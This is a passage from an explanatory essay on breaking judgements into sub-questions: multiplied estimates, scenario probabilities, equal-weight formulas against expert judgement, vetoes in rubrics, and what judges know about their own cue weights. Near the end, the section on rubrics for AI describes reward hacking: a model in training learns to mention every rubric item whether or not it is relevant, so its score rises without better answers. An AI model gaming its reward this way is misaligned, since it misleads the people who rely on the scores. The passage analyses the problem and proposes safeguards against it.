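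| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

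Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant. Among these, splitting improved the estimates for the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and made the estimates for the immigrants much worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong argue that people have little feeling for very large numbers and tend to replace them with smaller ones that sound more reasonable. As an example from their own field, they note that the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other researchers cited the figure without questioning it. If they are right, a split helps when it lets people avoid a large number they do not know. A split can also add a very large number to a question that had none, as the splits for immigrants and bank failures did by including the population of the United States.

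"Very large" is a rough criterion. The same distance has several more digits in inches than in miles, and MacGregor and Armstrong lowered their threshold from eight digits to seven after looking at the earlier data. Splitting also helped with the coin, even though its answer is tiny. A better criterion would compare the errors directly.

### When a product beats a direct estimate

When an estimate is the product of several parts, the errors in those parts multiply. If two parts are each 20% too high, the result is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one part is too high by a factor of 1.2 and the other is too low by the same factor, the errors cancel.

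Logarithms make this easier to handle, because they turn products into sums. Let the log error of an estimate be

e = log(estimate / true value).

If a quantity is the product of A and B, the log error of the split estimate is e_A + e_B. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

Var(e_A + e_B) = Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) + 2 Cov(e_A, e_B).

The covariance is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel. As long as neither method is systematically too high or too low, splitting helps only if

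Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) + 2 Cov(e_A, e_B) < Var(e_direct).

With more parts, one adds the variance of each part and twice the covariance of each pair.

For example, suppose a direct estimate is typically off by a factor of 10. If it is split into two parts that are multiplied together, each typically off by a factor of 3 with independent errors, the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7, so splitting helps. If the errors always go the same way, the product is off by a factor of 9, and splitting barely helps. If the parts are each off by a factor of 6 with independent errors, the product is off by a factor of about 12.6, which is worse than the direct estimate even though each part was easier to estimate than the whole.

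Bowkis and colleagues require each piece of a useful decomposition to be easier to judge correctly than the whole, but the last case shows that this condition is not strict enough for products. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor similarly recommends splitting only if one can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the target, but he adds that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

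Adding estimates usually produces a much smaller percentage error than multiplying them. If a total has four equal parts and each is typically off by 20%, independently of the others, the total is off by only about 10%, while a product of four such parts is off by about 44%. If all four parts are 20% too high, the sum is also 20% too high, but the product is more than twice the true value. An estimate of a country's car sales can therefore be much further off if someone multiplies population by ownership rate by replacement rate than if they add up sales by region.

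The formula explains the estimates of Argentine immigrants quite well. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a spread of one digit, or a factor of ten. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, each part of the split had the same spread as the whole, so no part was easier to estimate than the whole. If the errors in the three parts were independent, the product would have a spread of about 1.7 digits. The actual spread was 2.1 digits, from about 4,000 to 550,000, and MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the errors were not independent. People's estimates of the US population alone were typically off by a factor of about 2.

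The car accidents are more surprising, because splitting made people disagree more. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, so three quarters of the people were at least 16 times too low. The middle half of the split estimates was wider, at about 1.2 million to 63 million, but it included the true value of 24.1 million. (With a spread this wide, the typical error must have been at least about 2.5, so the 1.9 in the table looks slightly too good. The improvement from 93 is enormous either way.)

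The comparison of variances would have predicted that splitting would hurt here. It fails because it leaves out bias, the amount by which estimates are too high or too low on average. The full measure is

mean squared log error = variance + bias².

When people estimated the number of accidents directly, nearly all of the error was bias. Splitting replaced a number they had no feel for with smaller questions on which they did not all err in the same direction. This reduced the error far more than the extra scatter increased it. Biases in the parts add up, as the errors do, so splitting would not have removed the bias if people had underestimated every part.

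### When to stop splitting

The same comparison gives a stopping rule, because each part is a quantity that can be estimated directly or split further. A part should be split only if combining estimates of its pieces is likely to get closer to the truth than estimating the part directly. If no available split passes this test, the part should stay a leaf question.

The requirement gets stricter as the number of parts grows. With k independent and equally uncertain parts, the typical log error of each must be less than 1/√k of the direct estimate's. If the direct estimate is typically off by a factor of 10, two parts must each be within a factor of about 5, four parts within about 3.2, and nine parts within about 2.2. If smaller parts don't get easier to estimate at this rate, further splitting makes the combined estimate less accurate.

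When errors are correlated, splitting stops helping sooner. In the example with parts that are off by a factor of 3, suppose that each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The product of two parts is then off by a factor of about 6.7, which is still more accurate than the direct estimate. With three parts the factor is nearly 15, so the extra split makes the result worse than the direct estimate. A new part can also share its error with a part elsewhere in the tree. For instance, if two branches rely on the same guess about the population, an error in that guess enters the product twice, and someone who looks at only one branch will not see the problem.

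The easiest way to satisfy the rule is to look up a part's value, since a known value adds no error. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that in practice one would insert the true population. This is a good reason to split a question where reliable figures exist, even if another split seems more natural.

People do not know the size of their own errors in advance, and asking them how much they know is not enough to tell whether splitting will help. MacGregor and Armstrong's subjects rated their knowledge of both the world's wheat harvest and Argentine immigration at 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Splitting reduced the error on wheat by a factor of almost 7 but increased the error on immigration by a factor of almost 10, because the parts were easier to estimate than the target for wheat but not for immigration.

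MacGregor and Armstrong therefore suggest a trial with about 20 people. If the trial estimates suggest that the target is a very uncertain number of seven or more digits, they recommend comparing the spread of the direct estimates with the spread of the parts and of the recombined answers, and not splitting if the direct estimates agree more closely. This procedure would have given the right advice on the immigrants but the wrong advice on the car accidents, where the direct estimates agreed more closely but were far too low. In terms of the four tests, it substitutes consistency for accuracy, which works only if people do not share a bias.

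One partial remedy is to split the same quantity in two ways. If the film estimate built up from families is far from one built up from shops, at least one split contains a bad part. MacGregor's review recommends combining several such estimates into one. In an experiment he cites with Armstrong, people who had two estimates from different methods tended to settle on a figure between them. This compromise is sensible if the errors are unrelated, but it does not help if both splits rely on the same mistaken figure.

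### Splitting a probability by scenario

A probability can also be split into cases. To estimate the chance that a company will miss a loan payment next year, one might ask how likely a recession is, and how likely the company is to miss a payment with and without one. If the answers are 30%, 50% and 10%, the combination rule is a weighted average:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Forecasters call this conditioning on scenarios. In 1988, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed how errors in the parts carry over into the combined probability. In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, Kleinmuntz separates random from systematic errors and asks when combining the parts makes people more consistent despite the errors in each.

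The loan example shows how this works. If the estimate for a recession year is off by 10 percentage points, the result is off by only 3, because that scenario has a weight of 0.3. A 10-point error in the estimate for a normal year shifts the result by 7 points. A 10-point error in the probability of a recession shifts it by 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 points. If all three errors are typically 10 points and independent, the result is typically off by

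√(3² + 7² + 4²) ≈ 8.6 points.

This is slightly better than a direct estimate that is off by 10 points. But someone who is too pessimistic about the company will probably be too pessimistic in both scenarios. If those two errors always go together, the typical error is √(10² + 4²) ≈ 10.8 points, and splitting no longer helps.

A scenario that makes a large difference to the company, such as a recession, is useful to split on, but an error in its probability also matters more. The two conditional questions may be easier to answer because each describes a more definite situation. If the scenario were whether it rains on the day the payment is due, an error in its probability would do almost no harm, but the split would not help the forecaster.

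Using more scenarios can reduce error because independent errors partly average out. With four equally likely scenarios, the error from the conditional estimates is half that of a single one. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticises earlier analyses for assuming that people would estimate the parts equally precisely however many scenarios there were, which it argues is unreasonable and sometimes mathematically impossible. For instance, with 20 scenarios that average 5% each, most of the probabilities are too small for anyone to underestimate them by 10 points. Once the precision of the parts is allowed to change, splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and sometimes helps only near a particular number of scenarios.

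People also have to judge the probabilities of the scenarios, and support theory applies to those judgements. If different people judge each scenario on its own, the weights may add up to well over 100%, as they did for the four outcomes after a heart attack. Forcing the weights to add up to 100% may not solve this, since the doctors who diagnosed abdominal pain had to do so and their probability for gastroenteritis still halved when the list got longer. A forecaster who lists three kinds of recession and one kind of normal year may likewise put too much weight on recession.

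A less strict method uses the answers to sub-questions to inform a final judgement, without a fixed formula for combining them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which an AI forecaster writes one to five sub-questions, each with background information and rules for deciding the answer. Other AI forecasters answer them without knowing the main question. The first forecaster then uses their answers as additional input when it makes the main forecast. It can discount a bad sub-answer or consider something that the sub-questions missed. However, the forecast is harder to check, because an outsider can see the sub-answers but cannot recompute the forecast from them.

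### Ranges that are too narrow

People often need a range as well as a single number. A manager who asks how long a software project will take also wants to know how late it could be. Splitting the project into tasks seems an obvious way to find out, because it makes people think about the work in detail.

In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) tested this with advanced programming students, who estimated how long whole projects and their separate tasks would take them. Some estimates were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but the ranges they gave were nearly always much too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimates, when only about one in fifty should have. Splitting the projects into tasks did not help, and neither did training in estimation or changes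 to the wording and order of the questions.

Adding up task estimates may be part of the problem in practice. Suppose a programmer expects nine tasks to take 10 hours each, give or take 2. If the errors are independent, the total is 90 hours, give or take 6. If the programmer misunderstood the system and every task overruns by 2 hours, the total is off by 18. A list of tasks can also leave out work that nobody foresaw, much as the mechanics' tree left out causes, and adding up precise estimates for the listed tasks doesn't widen the range to allow for the missing ones.

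MacGregor and Armstrong found that people were slightly less overconfident when they split a problem into parts, but this was because they expected fewer of their answers to be accurate. Over the ten problems, people who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. People who worked from parts expected 33%, and 9% were. Splitting removed some enormous errors, but it did not produce more answers within 10% of the truth.

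The method that helped in Connolly and Dean's experiments was encouraging the students to set generous upper and lower limits on how long the work could plausibly take. Connolly and Dean link the narrow ranges to people considering too few of the ways the work could go. Splitting a project into its expected tasks adds detail to the plan people already have in mind, whereas asking for generous limits makes them consider how the plan could turn out differently.

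## Scoring separate criteria and combining the scores

Many judgements concern the quality of something, so nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. For example, a midwife examining a newborn wants to know how well the baby is doing. The Apgar score replaces her overall impression with five smaller judgements. She gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then adds them up for a total between 0 and 10.

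Anyone who designs such a score has to choose the criteria, decide how to score each one, and fix a combination rule in advance. Psychologists have compared this procedure with holistic judgement since the 1950s, mostly in cases where an outcome became known later, such as a student's grades. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call a method clinical when people combine the information by thinking or talking it over, even outside a clinic, and mechanical when a formula combines it.

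### Equal weights

In 1969, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 students whom their department had admitted a few years earlier. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports how well the students' application files had predicted these ratings. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave equal weight to entrance-test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

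The three numbers need a common scale before anyone can add them. Test scores ran from about 500 to 800 among serious applicants and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so in a raw sum the grades would count for almost nothing. The usual solution is to measure how far each number is from the average, in standard deviations:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation.

Dawes compares an applicant with a test score of 750 and grades of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Suppose the averages are 650 and 3.5 and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25. If we count how many standard deviations each number is from its average and add the results, the first applicant gets 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53 and the second gets 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20. Most people would agree that a high test score can make up for weaker grades to some extent, but they can only guess to what extent without knowing how much both numbers vary.

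The committee's correlation of 0.19 is a rough figure because only 23 of the students had comparable committee ratings. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The better evidence is that the same pattern appears in all five studies that Dawes compares. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome. For the "fitted weights", researchers used regression, a statistical procedure for finding the best weights, on some of the cases and then tested the resulting weights on others.

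| What the judges predicted | Judges (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

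Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and usually beat fitted weights too. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per criterion before they do better than equal ones. They did better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten criteria, or nine students per criterion. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists who made the psychiatric predictions did better than equal weights, so the average does not hide many good judges.

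It may seem odd that the weights matter so little. Suppose that X and Y are two standardised criteria that are unrelated to each other. One committee ranks applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The committees disagree strongly about which criterion is more important, but their totals still have a correlation of

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.8.

If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as two measures of academic ability might, the totals correlate at 0.93. Counting a criterion in the wrong direction does far more damage, because X + Y and X − Y are uncorrelated.

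Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and scoring criteria but bad at combining the scores. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined their scores for the separate features did.

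More criteria do not always help. In another study, bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios they had asked for. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, but the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% correctly.

The smaller questions can also go to different people. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and the two sides argued about particular bullets without separating what a bullet should do from how each one behaved. As Dawes recounts, Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The properties were the chance of stopping someone from firing back, the chance of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet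 that was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. All but eight of the bullets were matched or beaten on every property by some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

### The same information, combined in two ways

A comparison between a judge and a formula is fair only if the formula has no extra information. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, therefore chose studies of hiring and admissions in which the experts had seen everything that went into the formula. In many of them, the experts had seen more. The 17 studies, with 25 samples, gave these average correlations with later results:

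| Later result | Experts' overall judgement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Performance in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Other academic success, such as finishing a degree | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The formula's advantage over holistic judgement is largest in predicting job performance. For a firm that hires three in ten applicants, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that judging holistically can lose about a quarter of the good hires that the selection process would otherwise add. However, fitted weights predict the cases they were fitted to better than new ones, and under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five results. In one study of only 38 students, the faculty's ratings did much better than the formula, at 0.74 against 0.54.

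Kuncel and colleagues argue that experts do worse than the formula mostly because they are inconsistent. An expert might give a lot of weight to one candidate's career history and very little to another's. If these adjustments reflected insight, adding the experts' judgements to the formula would improve its predictions, but the earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues review found little or no improvement.

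The advantage is smaller in the wider literature. Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and had a small advantage or none in the rest.

These studies all measured success by a later outcome, but often there is no suitable outcome, or it comes too late to use. Dawes says that admissions committees would like to predict something like a student's long-term professional fulfilment, which nobody can measure until decades later. He argues that adding up the relevant criteria is still better than intuition in such cases. That is reasonable if the formula's advantage comes from consistency, which does not depend on measuring the outcome. But without a measured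 outcome, nobody can check whether the committee has left out a criterion that matters.

### Judging separately and combining by rule

When scoring by criteria, the judge considers each part of a case separately, and a rule combines the parts instead of the judge. Either change can help without the other. The Hodgkin's study shows the effect of the rule alone, because the same doctors had already scored the separate features before they gave the overall ratings that failed. The hiring studies are also mainly about the rule.

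In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) tested scoring separate criteria and combining the scores as a single change. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. People at scientific conventions rated talks either with one overall score or on five criteria. Raters agreed more with separate ratings in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four. In a second experiment, with posters, agreement was again higher with separate ratings, but not significantly.

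Part of this may be simple averaging. If each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of k ratings has an error of

√(1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. With five independent ratings, this is 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a charming speaker gets higher marks on everything, it is 0.77. Five scores are therefore steadier than one even if the rater thinks no more carefully about any of them, but much less so when one impression affects them all. The experiment also measured only consistency, since there was no true score for the talks.

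*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports later experiments in which people evaluated colleges and job applicants. Some of the tests compared the ratings with the same person's choices between pairs, so they roughly measure fidelity. Totals built from separate ratings matched those choices better than holistic ratings did when people judged 10 colleges, but not when they judged 60. The totals also followed the four cues in each description more closely, though that is expected when people rate the cues one at a time.

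The participants preferred the holistic method in all three experiments. Arkes and colleagues tested whether this was because an overall rating makes it easier for people to count things they like but know they should ignore. Participants did generally distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant cues when they gave separate ratings. They may also have preferred an overall rating because it let them count relevant things that the list left out.

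### Delaying the verdict

A less drastic approach is to score the parts separately but let people make the final decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed this in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) for choices such as whether to buy a company or launch a new kind of product. They call it the mediating assessments protocol.

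The managers first list the assessments that the decision depends on, such as how strong the target company's finances are and how well its staff would fit in. They then have each one evaluated separately, by different people if possible, so that a good impression of the finances does not affect the assessment of the staff. At the final meeting, they go through the assessments one by one and score each before moving on. They discuss the decision itself only once they have all the scores, and they may then use their intuition. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from a later book by Kahneman and Sibony with Cass Sunstein, describes the main purpose as reducing noise, or random variation between judgements. In an interview in the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition".

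The protocol should bring the benefits of judging the parts separately, but not those of combining the scores by rule. Evidence from hiring suggests that this loses a good deal of accuracy, because managers can still weigh the finances heavily in one deal and lightly in the next. But it also lets them respond to something that nobody put on the list. This trade-off is easier to defend for acquisitions than for hiring. A large employer sees enough applicants to find out which criteria predict success, whereas a company may make only a few acquisitions in a decade, each with its own risks. The proposal extrapolates from research on hiring to strategic decisions.

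### When one flaw should decide

A weighted sum lets merits make up for faults at a fixed rate. This is harmless in most of the studies so far, where somewhat better grades can make up for a somewhat lower test score. But the sum is misleading when a single fault makes the rest worthless.

Suppose a patient with a penicillin allergy asks how to treat an ear infection, and three people write answers. Answer A is complete and very clear, but it recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Answer B is mediocre but safe. Answer C is safe and thorough but badly written. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 10 on four criteria and gives safety twice the weight of any other.

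| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Safety for this patient | 0.4 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| **Minimum** | | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Veto if safety is below 5, otherwise weighted sum** | | rejected | 6.2 | 7.6 |

The weighted sum ranks A, the dangerous answer, above B, the mediocre one. The minimum, which counts only the worst score, ranks A last, but it also ranks B above C because it treats a low score for writing the same as a low score for medical content. The veto rejects A and sensibly ranks C above B.

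Giving safety more weight corrects this ranking but can distort others. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and the other three criteria share the rest equally, A falls to 4.6 and B rises to about 6.5. But the difference between 8 and 9 for safety now counts as much as 1.5 points on each of the other criteria, so a slightly more cautious answer can beat a much more useful one. A single weight has to express both how bad a failure is and how much it matters to do well rather than adequately, and no value is right for both.

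The Apgar score largely avoids this problem because its parts are physically connected. A baby without a heartbeat will not be breathing, moving or pink, so the other scores fall too. The parts of a written answer are not connected in this way.

The example also breaks a condition that Dawes sets for linear models. They work well when a higher score on each criterion predicts a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. But if an answer recommends the wrong drug, better writing may make things worse, because the patient is more likely to follow the advice. If the condition fails only in rare cases, a formula can still correlate well with the outcome overall. If one answer in 500 is dangerous, misjudging it will hardly affect the correlation, even though it may be the answer a safety check is meant to catch.

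The minimum and the veto are sensitive to mistakes in single scores. If an answer deserves 7 on all four criteria and the grader gives each one 6 or 8 at random, the average is right in the long run, but the minimum is 6 in 15 cases out of 16. If ten vetoes each wrongly fail a good answer 5% of the time, independently of one another, together they reject about 40% of good answers. The strict dominance rule in the 2026 study of rubric modifications had the same weakness.

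It is therefore best to keep vetoes for the few faults that outweigh everything else and to score those faults more carefully, perhaps with two graders. A written veto also differs from letting the judge overrule the formula whenever it seems wrong, because it applies to everyone and an outsider can check that it did. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a successful diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", though no psychologist had shown that they could do better. He also points out that an admissions committee that makes an exception for a talented applicant with a low score rejects someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

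### Marking essays and papers

In analytic marking, teachers score an essay separately on criteria such as argument, structure and grammar, then add up the scores. Students can see where they lost marks, and someone else can check the addition. The educational researcher Royce Sadler is one of the method's main critics. In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler describes holistic marking as making an overall judgement first and unpacking it afterwards, and argues that the analytic approach has weak theoretical backing and often leads to unsound judgements. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that criteria fixed in advance do not capture how markers weigh many qualities at once, and that using them can distort grades.

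An essay can be better than its scores suggest, for example if a loose structure suits an unusual argument. The marker then has to break the scoring rule, adjust the separate scores until the total looks right, or accept a grade she thinks is wrong. Adjusting the scores makes the total match her overall judgement, but it removes much of the reason for scoring the criteria separately. The objection that a rule can misjudge unusual cases is strongest for essays, where no later outcome shows whether the marker or the rule was right. In hiring, where there are such outcomes, the judge's sense that a case was special usually turned out to be a poor guide.

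The order of marking also matters. *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011) found that it affected the marks essays received, and recommends giving the holistic score first to keep the two scores independent. The mediating assessments protocol puts the holistic judgement last, because Kahneman and his colleagues want the separate assessments to influence the final decision. Singer and LeMahieu's order is better for measuring a rubric's fidelity, because a holistic verdict given after the separate scores will tend to agree with them.

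Another method, forced-choice comparison, uses no scores. A rater reads two whole texts and says which is better. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*. Teams had worked on 17 problems with known answers, including logic puzzles, probability questions and locating a photograph, and had written 279 explanations of their reasoning. Raters saw two explanations of the same problem and chose the one that justified its answer better. When one of the two answers was more accurate, 218 people recruited online preferred its explanation 62.2% of the time, and people with expertise in judging reasoning did so 74.4% of the time.

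Guessing would have been right half the time, so the novices were only a little better than chance. Pairs of novices agreed 71% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 81% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures are about 0.41 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The method ranks essays consistently without raters having to agree on criteria, but a student who asks why an essay lost learns only that a rater preferred another one.

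Comparing every pair is also slow, since a hundred essays make 4,950 pairs. Raters can instead place each new essay in a sorted list, which takes about six or seven comparisons per essay, or roughly 600 in all. This requires their preferences to be transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Marcoci and colleagues found that a method of this kind lost little accuracy.

At the other extreme, *STRICTA* (Dycke, Zečević and colleagues, 2024) splits the assessment of a biomedical paper into 45 steps. The team built the procedure from interviews with two experienced researchers, a postdoc and a professor, and tried it out with three doctoral students. In some steps the assessor reads part of the paper. In others they extract information, such as the results in a figure, or draw a conclusion, such as whether the results are plausible. The last step is a verdict on the paper.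 More than 40 biomedical researchers and students then used the procedure on 22 papers.

The assessors reached only moderate agreement on the steps (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42), even though they had detailed instructions, an example for every step and only yes-or-no answers to choose from. Dycke and colleagues found that differences in prior knowledge were a key source of disagreement. Someone who knows the related work may find a result implausible that looks fine to everyone else, and smaller steps do not give the others that knowledge. They also found that a paper's writing style had a major effect on the overall assessment. Splitting the task did not prevent this, but it showed how much style counted.

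### Rubrics for AI systems

AI developers use rubrics for answers that have no single correct form. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI collected 5,000 conversations about health and had 262 physicians help write a separate rubric for each. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, or that it does not invent a dose. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

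(points earned, minus penalties) / (maximum possible points).

This is a weighted sum, so points earned on other criteria can outweigh a fatal flaw. If the maximum is 50 points, an answer that earns 42 but loses 10 for recommending a dangerous drug scores 64%, while a safe answer that earns 30 scores 60%.

OpenAI found that its AI grader agreed with physicians about whether an answer met a criterion roughly as often as physicians agreed with one another. This supports the individual scores but not the total. Testing the total would also require asking physicians which of two whole answers they prefer and checking whether they choose the one with the higher score.

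In the DEER experiment on research reports, experts' guidance for the particular task helped more than a longer list of criteria. This fits Dawes's view that the valuable part of expertise is knowing what to look for. It also counts against long, generic rubrics, since a hundred criteria that apply to every report can still miss the one that matters for a particular report.

Rubrics can also provide the reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, trained language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. One checks each criterion separately and calculates

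reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The other shows an AI grader the whole rubric and asks for one overall score. The overall score worked at least as well as the formula.

The hiring results seem to point the other way, but they come from a different situation. In hiring, the formula replaced people who changed their weights from one candidate to the next, and an AI grader given the rubric may be more consistent than they were. It can also detect when an answer meets a criterion only superficially, or when one mistake undermines the rest, which the formula cannot do. However, its overall score is harder to check because an outsider can't recompute it like a weighted sum.

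Training a model on these scores creates a problem that did not arise in the studies of judges. Dawes's formula predicted the success of students who had never seen it. A model in training is repeatedly rewarded for whatever raises its score, whether or not its answers improve. If a rubric gives points for mentioning side effects, emergency symptoms and follow-up appointments, the model can earn the points by mentioning all three in every answer, even when someone has asked about a blister.

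A simple model shows why a good correlation with quality before training is not enough. Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and surface features, such as mentioning every listed topic, and the two vary equally and independently among ordinary answers. The score then correlates with quality at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, higher than any formula in the hiring studies achieved on average. Now suppose training improves the surface features by three standard deviations, because they are easy to learn, and quality by half of one. The score rises by 3.5 of these standard deviations, but six sevenths of the gain comes from surface features.

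Holistic grading has the same weakness, as the effect of writing style on the biomedical assessors suggests. A model trained on overall ratings can learn to write in a style that graders like, just as one trained on a rubric can learn to mention the listed items. Penalties for irrelevant or padded material help if the rubric writer thinks to include them. Another safeguard is to set aside some answers and have experts compare them in pairs, judging each answer as a whole without seeing the rubric. If rubric scores keep rising during training while the experts' preferences stay the same, the model is probably learning to match the rubric without giving better answers.

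The experts would then have to say what the rubric missed, so that someone can add a criterion for it. This is easy if the rubric missed a wrong dose, but harder if they prefer one answer and can only say that the other feels as though its author did not understand the patient.

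## What judges can report about their own reasons

An expert may be able to say only that an answer feels as though its author did not understand the patient. Before anyone can turn that feeling into a criterion, they have to find out what in the answer produced it, and the obvious way is to ask the expert. Anyone who splits her own verdict into sub-questions relies on the same kind of self-report, because she can only ask about things she believes she is using. Psychologists have tested these reports since the 1960s, mostly by comparing the reasons people give with the pattern in their verdicts.

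### Stated weights and fitted weights

In the standard test, researchers collect one person's verdicts on many cases and use regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce those verdicts. They then ask the person how much weight she gave each cue and compare her answers with the regression weights.

Suppose a reader rates eight research reports for trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Each report has good or bad sources, good or bad data, and good or bad prose, and the eight cover every combination.

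| Sources | Data | Prose | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | bad | 32 |
| bad | bad | good | 58 |
| bad | good | bad | 43 |
| bad | good | good | 77 |
| good | bad | bad | 38 |
| good | bad | good | 72 |
| good | good | bad | 57 |
| good | good | good | 83 |

The four reports with good prose average 72.5 and the other four 42.5, so good prose is worth 30 points to her. The same calculation gives 15 points for data and 10 for sources. The fitted model is

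rating = 30 + 10 × sources + 15 × data + 30 × prose,

where each cue is 1 if good and 0 if bad. It comes within 2 points of every rating. As shares of the total, the weights are 18% for sources, 27% for data and 55% for prose. If she says that she gave 30% to sources, 50% to data and 20% to prose, she is wrong about what influenced her most.

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early studies of this kind in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. Judges tended to overstate the weight they gave to minor cues and understate how much they relied on a few major ones. A handful of cues often accounted for nearly everything predictable about a person's verdicts, even when the person believed they had used many more. The psychologist Roger Shepard had suggested in 1964 that this happens because people remember considering each factor at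 some time, but do not notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once.

A mismatch can appear even when the judge is right about how she judges. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the test compares two attempts to recover her policy, one from her verdicts and one from her description, and either can fail. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors, and found that how much one factor counted often depended on the others. For example, a broker might worry about debt only when earnings are falling. No single weight for debt can express this rule, so a broker who described it correctly could still seem to lack insight.

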